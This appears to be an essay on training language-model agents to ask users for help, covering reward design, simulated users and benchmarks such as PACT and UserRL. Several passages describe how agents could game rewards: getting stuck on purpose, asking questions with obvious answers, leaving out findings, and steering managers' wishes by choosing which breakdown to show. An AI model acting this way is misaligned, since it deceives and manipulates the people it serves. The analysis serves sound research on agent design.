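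People found the work hardest when the robot never asked for help, because they had to keep watching it. A pause can therefore save some of the user's attention, if they trust the agent to ask for help when it needs it.

However, the robot could in principle earn more reward by getting stuck on purpose. It earned 1 for a step in which it explored new ground, but between 6 and 11 if it asked for help and then made progress, even if it would have made the same progress alone. Nothing in the trial suggests that it got stuck on purpose, since it made fewer requests than the robot with fixed limits. Jiang and colleagues also replayed 40 situations with and without help, and the robot explored 7.7 m² more with help. Rewarding that difference would be better than rewarding any progress that follows a request.

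Developers could train language-model agents on records of questions and replies in the same way. But the records would contain little information about cases where the agent pressed ahead, and none about wishes the user never formed because the agent didn't report a finding.

### What an agent learns from users with fixed wishes

Most of the simulated users above know what they want before the conversation begins. They have a photograph to reproduce, an article to write or a table to book. The people in *PACT* change their intentions during the day, but because of their character, habits and the time rather than because the robot tells them something surprising.

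Suppose a developer trains the subscription agent with simulated managers who each want either the campaign or the other work from the start, whatever the analysis finds. The overall proportions are the same as before, so 68.5% want the campaign. Building it without asking yields 7.48 on average, and asking first yields 9, so the agent learns to ask at the start and follow the answer.

Real managers who have not seen the analysis will say they want the campaign because they ordered it. The agent then builds it regardless of the finding and gets 7.48 − 1 = 6.48. It would have got 8.12 by using the finding without asking. The training that improved its results with simulated managers has made them worse with real ones.

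The same training discourages the agent from showing what it finds. A simulated manager whose goal is fixed gains nothing from reading that a third of lost subscribers were students. If the reward penalizes length, as in *CollabLLM*, the agent scores higher by leaving the figure out.

A training set that teaches an agent about contingent preferences would need tasks with findings that change what the user wants, and matching findings that don't. It would also need some tasks in which the user has nothing to add, which HiL-Bench lacks.

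The simulated users would have to form some preferences only after the agent passes on the relevant information, as CoPref's shoppers do after seeing an example or hearing an explanation. The same user should be able to form different preferences depending on what the agent finds. Some users should also misread questions or approve them without reading them. The harm from wrong work should vary between tasks.

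Simulated managers should also react in each way about as often as real ones do. If 30% of simulated managers abandon the campaign after a price finding but only 5% of real ones do, the agent will learn to ask every time the cause is price and lose 0.6 on average each time it asks. Developers, like testers, need to know how real managers react, because they can't get these proportions by asking a language model to imagine managers.

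### How an agent could exploit the reward

An agent rewarded for good questions can earn points by asking ones with obvious answers. A judge might score "Should the emails be in English?" well because it is clear, specific and relevant, even if the company has only ever written in English. If the agent is penalized for the effort its questions require from the user, it may ask "Shall I continue?" instead of "Do you still want the campaign, given that most people left because of poor support?", which is harder to answer but much more useful.

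Developers can remove the first temptation by giving no reward for asking a question. The agent's reward is then the value of the finished work minus a penalty for any interruption, so a question with a predictable answer can only lower it. This also limits the second temptation, because a vague question that leads to the wrong work earns little reward.

Steering the user is harder to prevent. Simulated users with fixed wishes give an agent no practice in manipulation, because it cannot change what they want. More realistic users would give it that practice, because they form wishes in response to what they see. Suppose managers ask the subscription agent for regional campaigns or student plans, depending on which breakdown it shows them, and rate the campaigns 9 and the plans 6. An agent trained on those ratings will learn to show the regional breakdown and leave out the student one.

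In one *UserRL* environment, the agent argues against a simulated user's opinion and earns points when the user changes their mind. The best version of the trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.54 in this environment, compared with 0.38 for GPT-4o. The same model also learned to find out what travelers want. Qian and colleagues treat persuasion as one of several communication skills, but an agent that can both discover what users want and change it may use whichever skill earns the higher reward.

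Developers can partly fix this with simulated users, because they write the rules for how those users form their wishes. They can work out what the manager would have chosen after seeing both breakdowns and reward the agent based on that choice. If the manager would have preferred the student plan, the agent gains little by hiding the figure. This works when the manager has a fixed goal and learns from the breakdowns only how to reach it. If seeing one breakdown changes what the manager cares about, the choice may depend on which came first, and the developer has to decide which order the agent should use.
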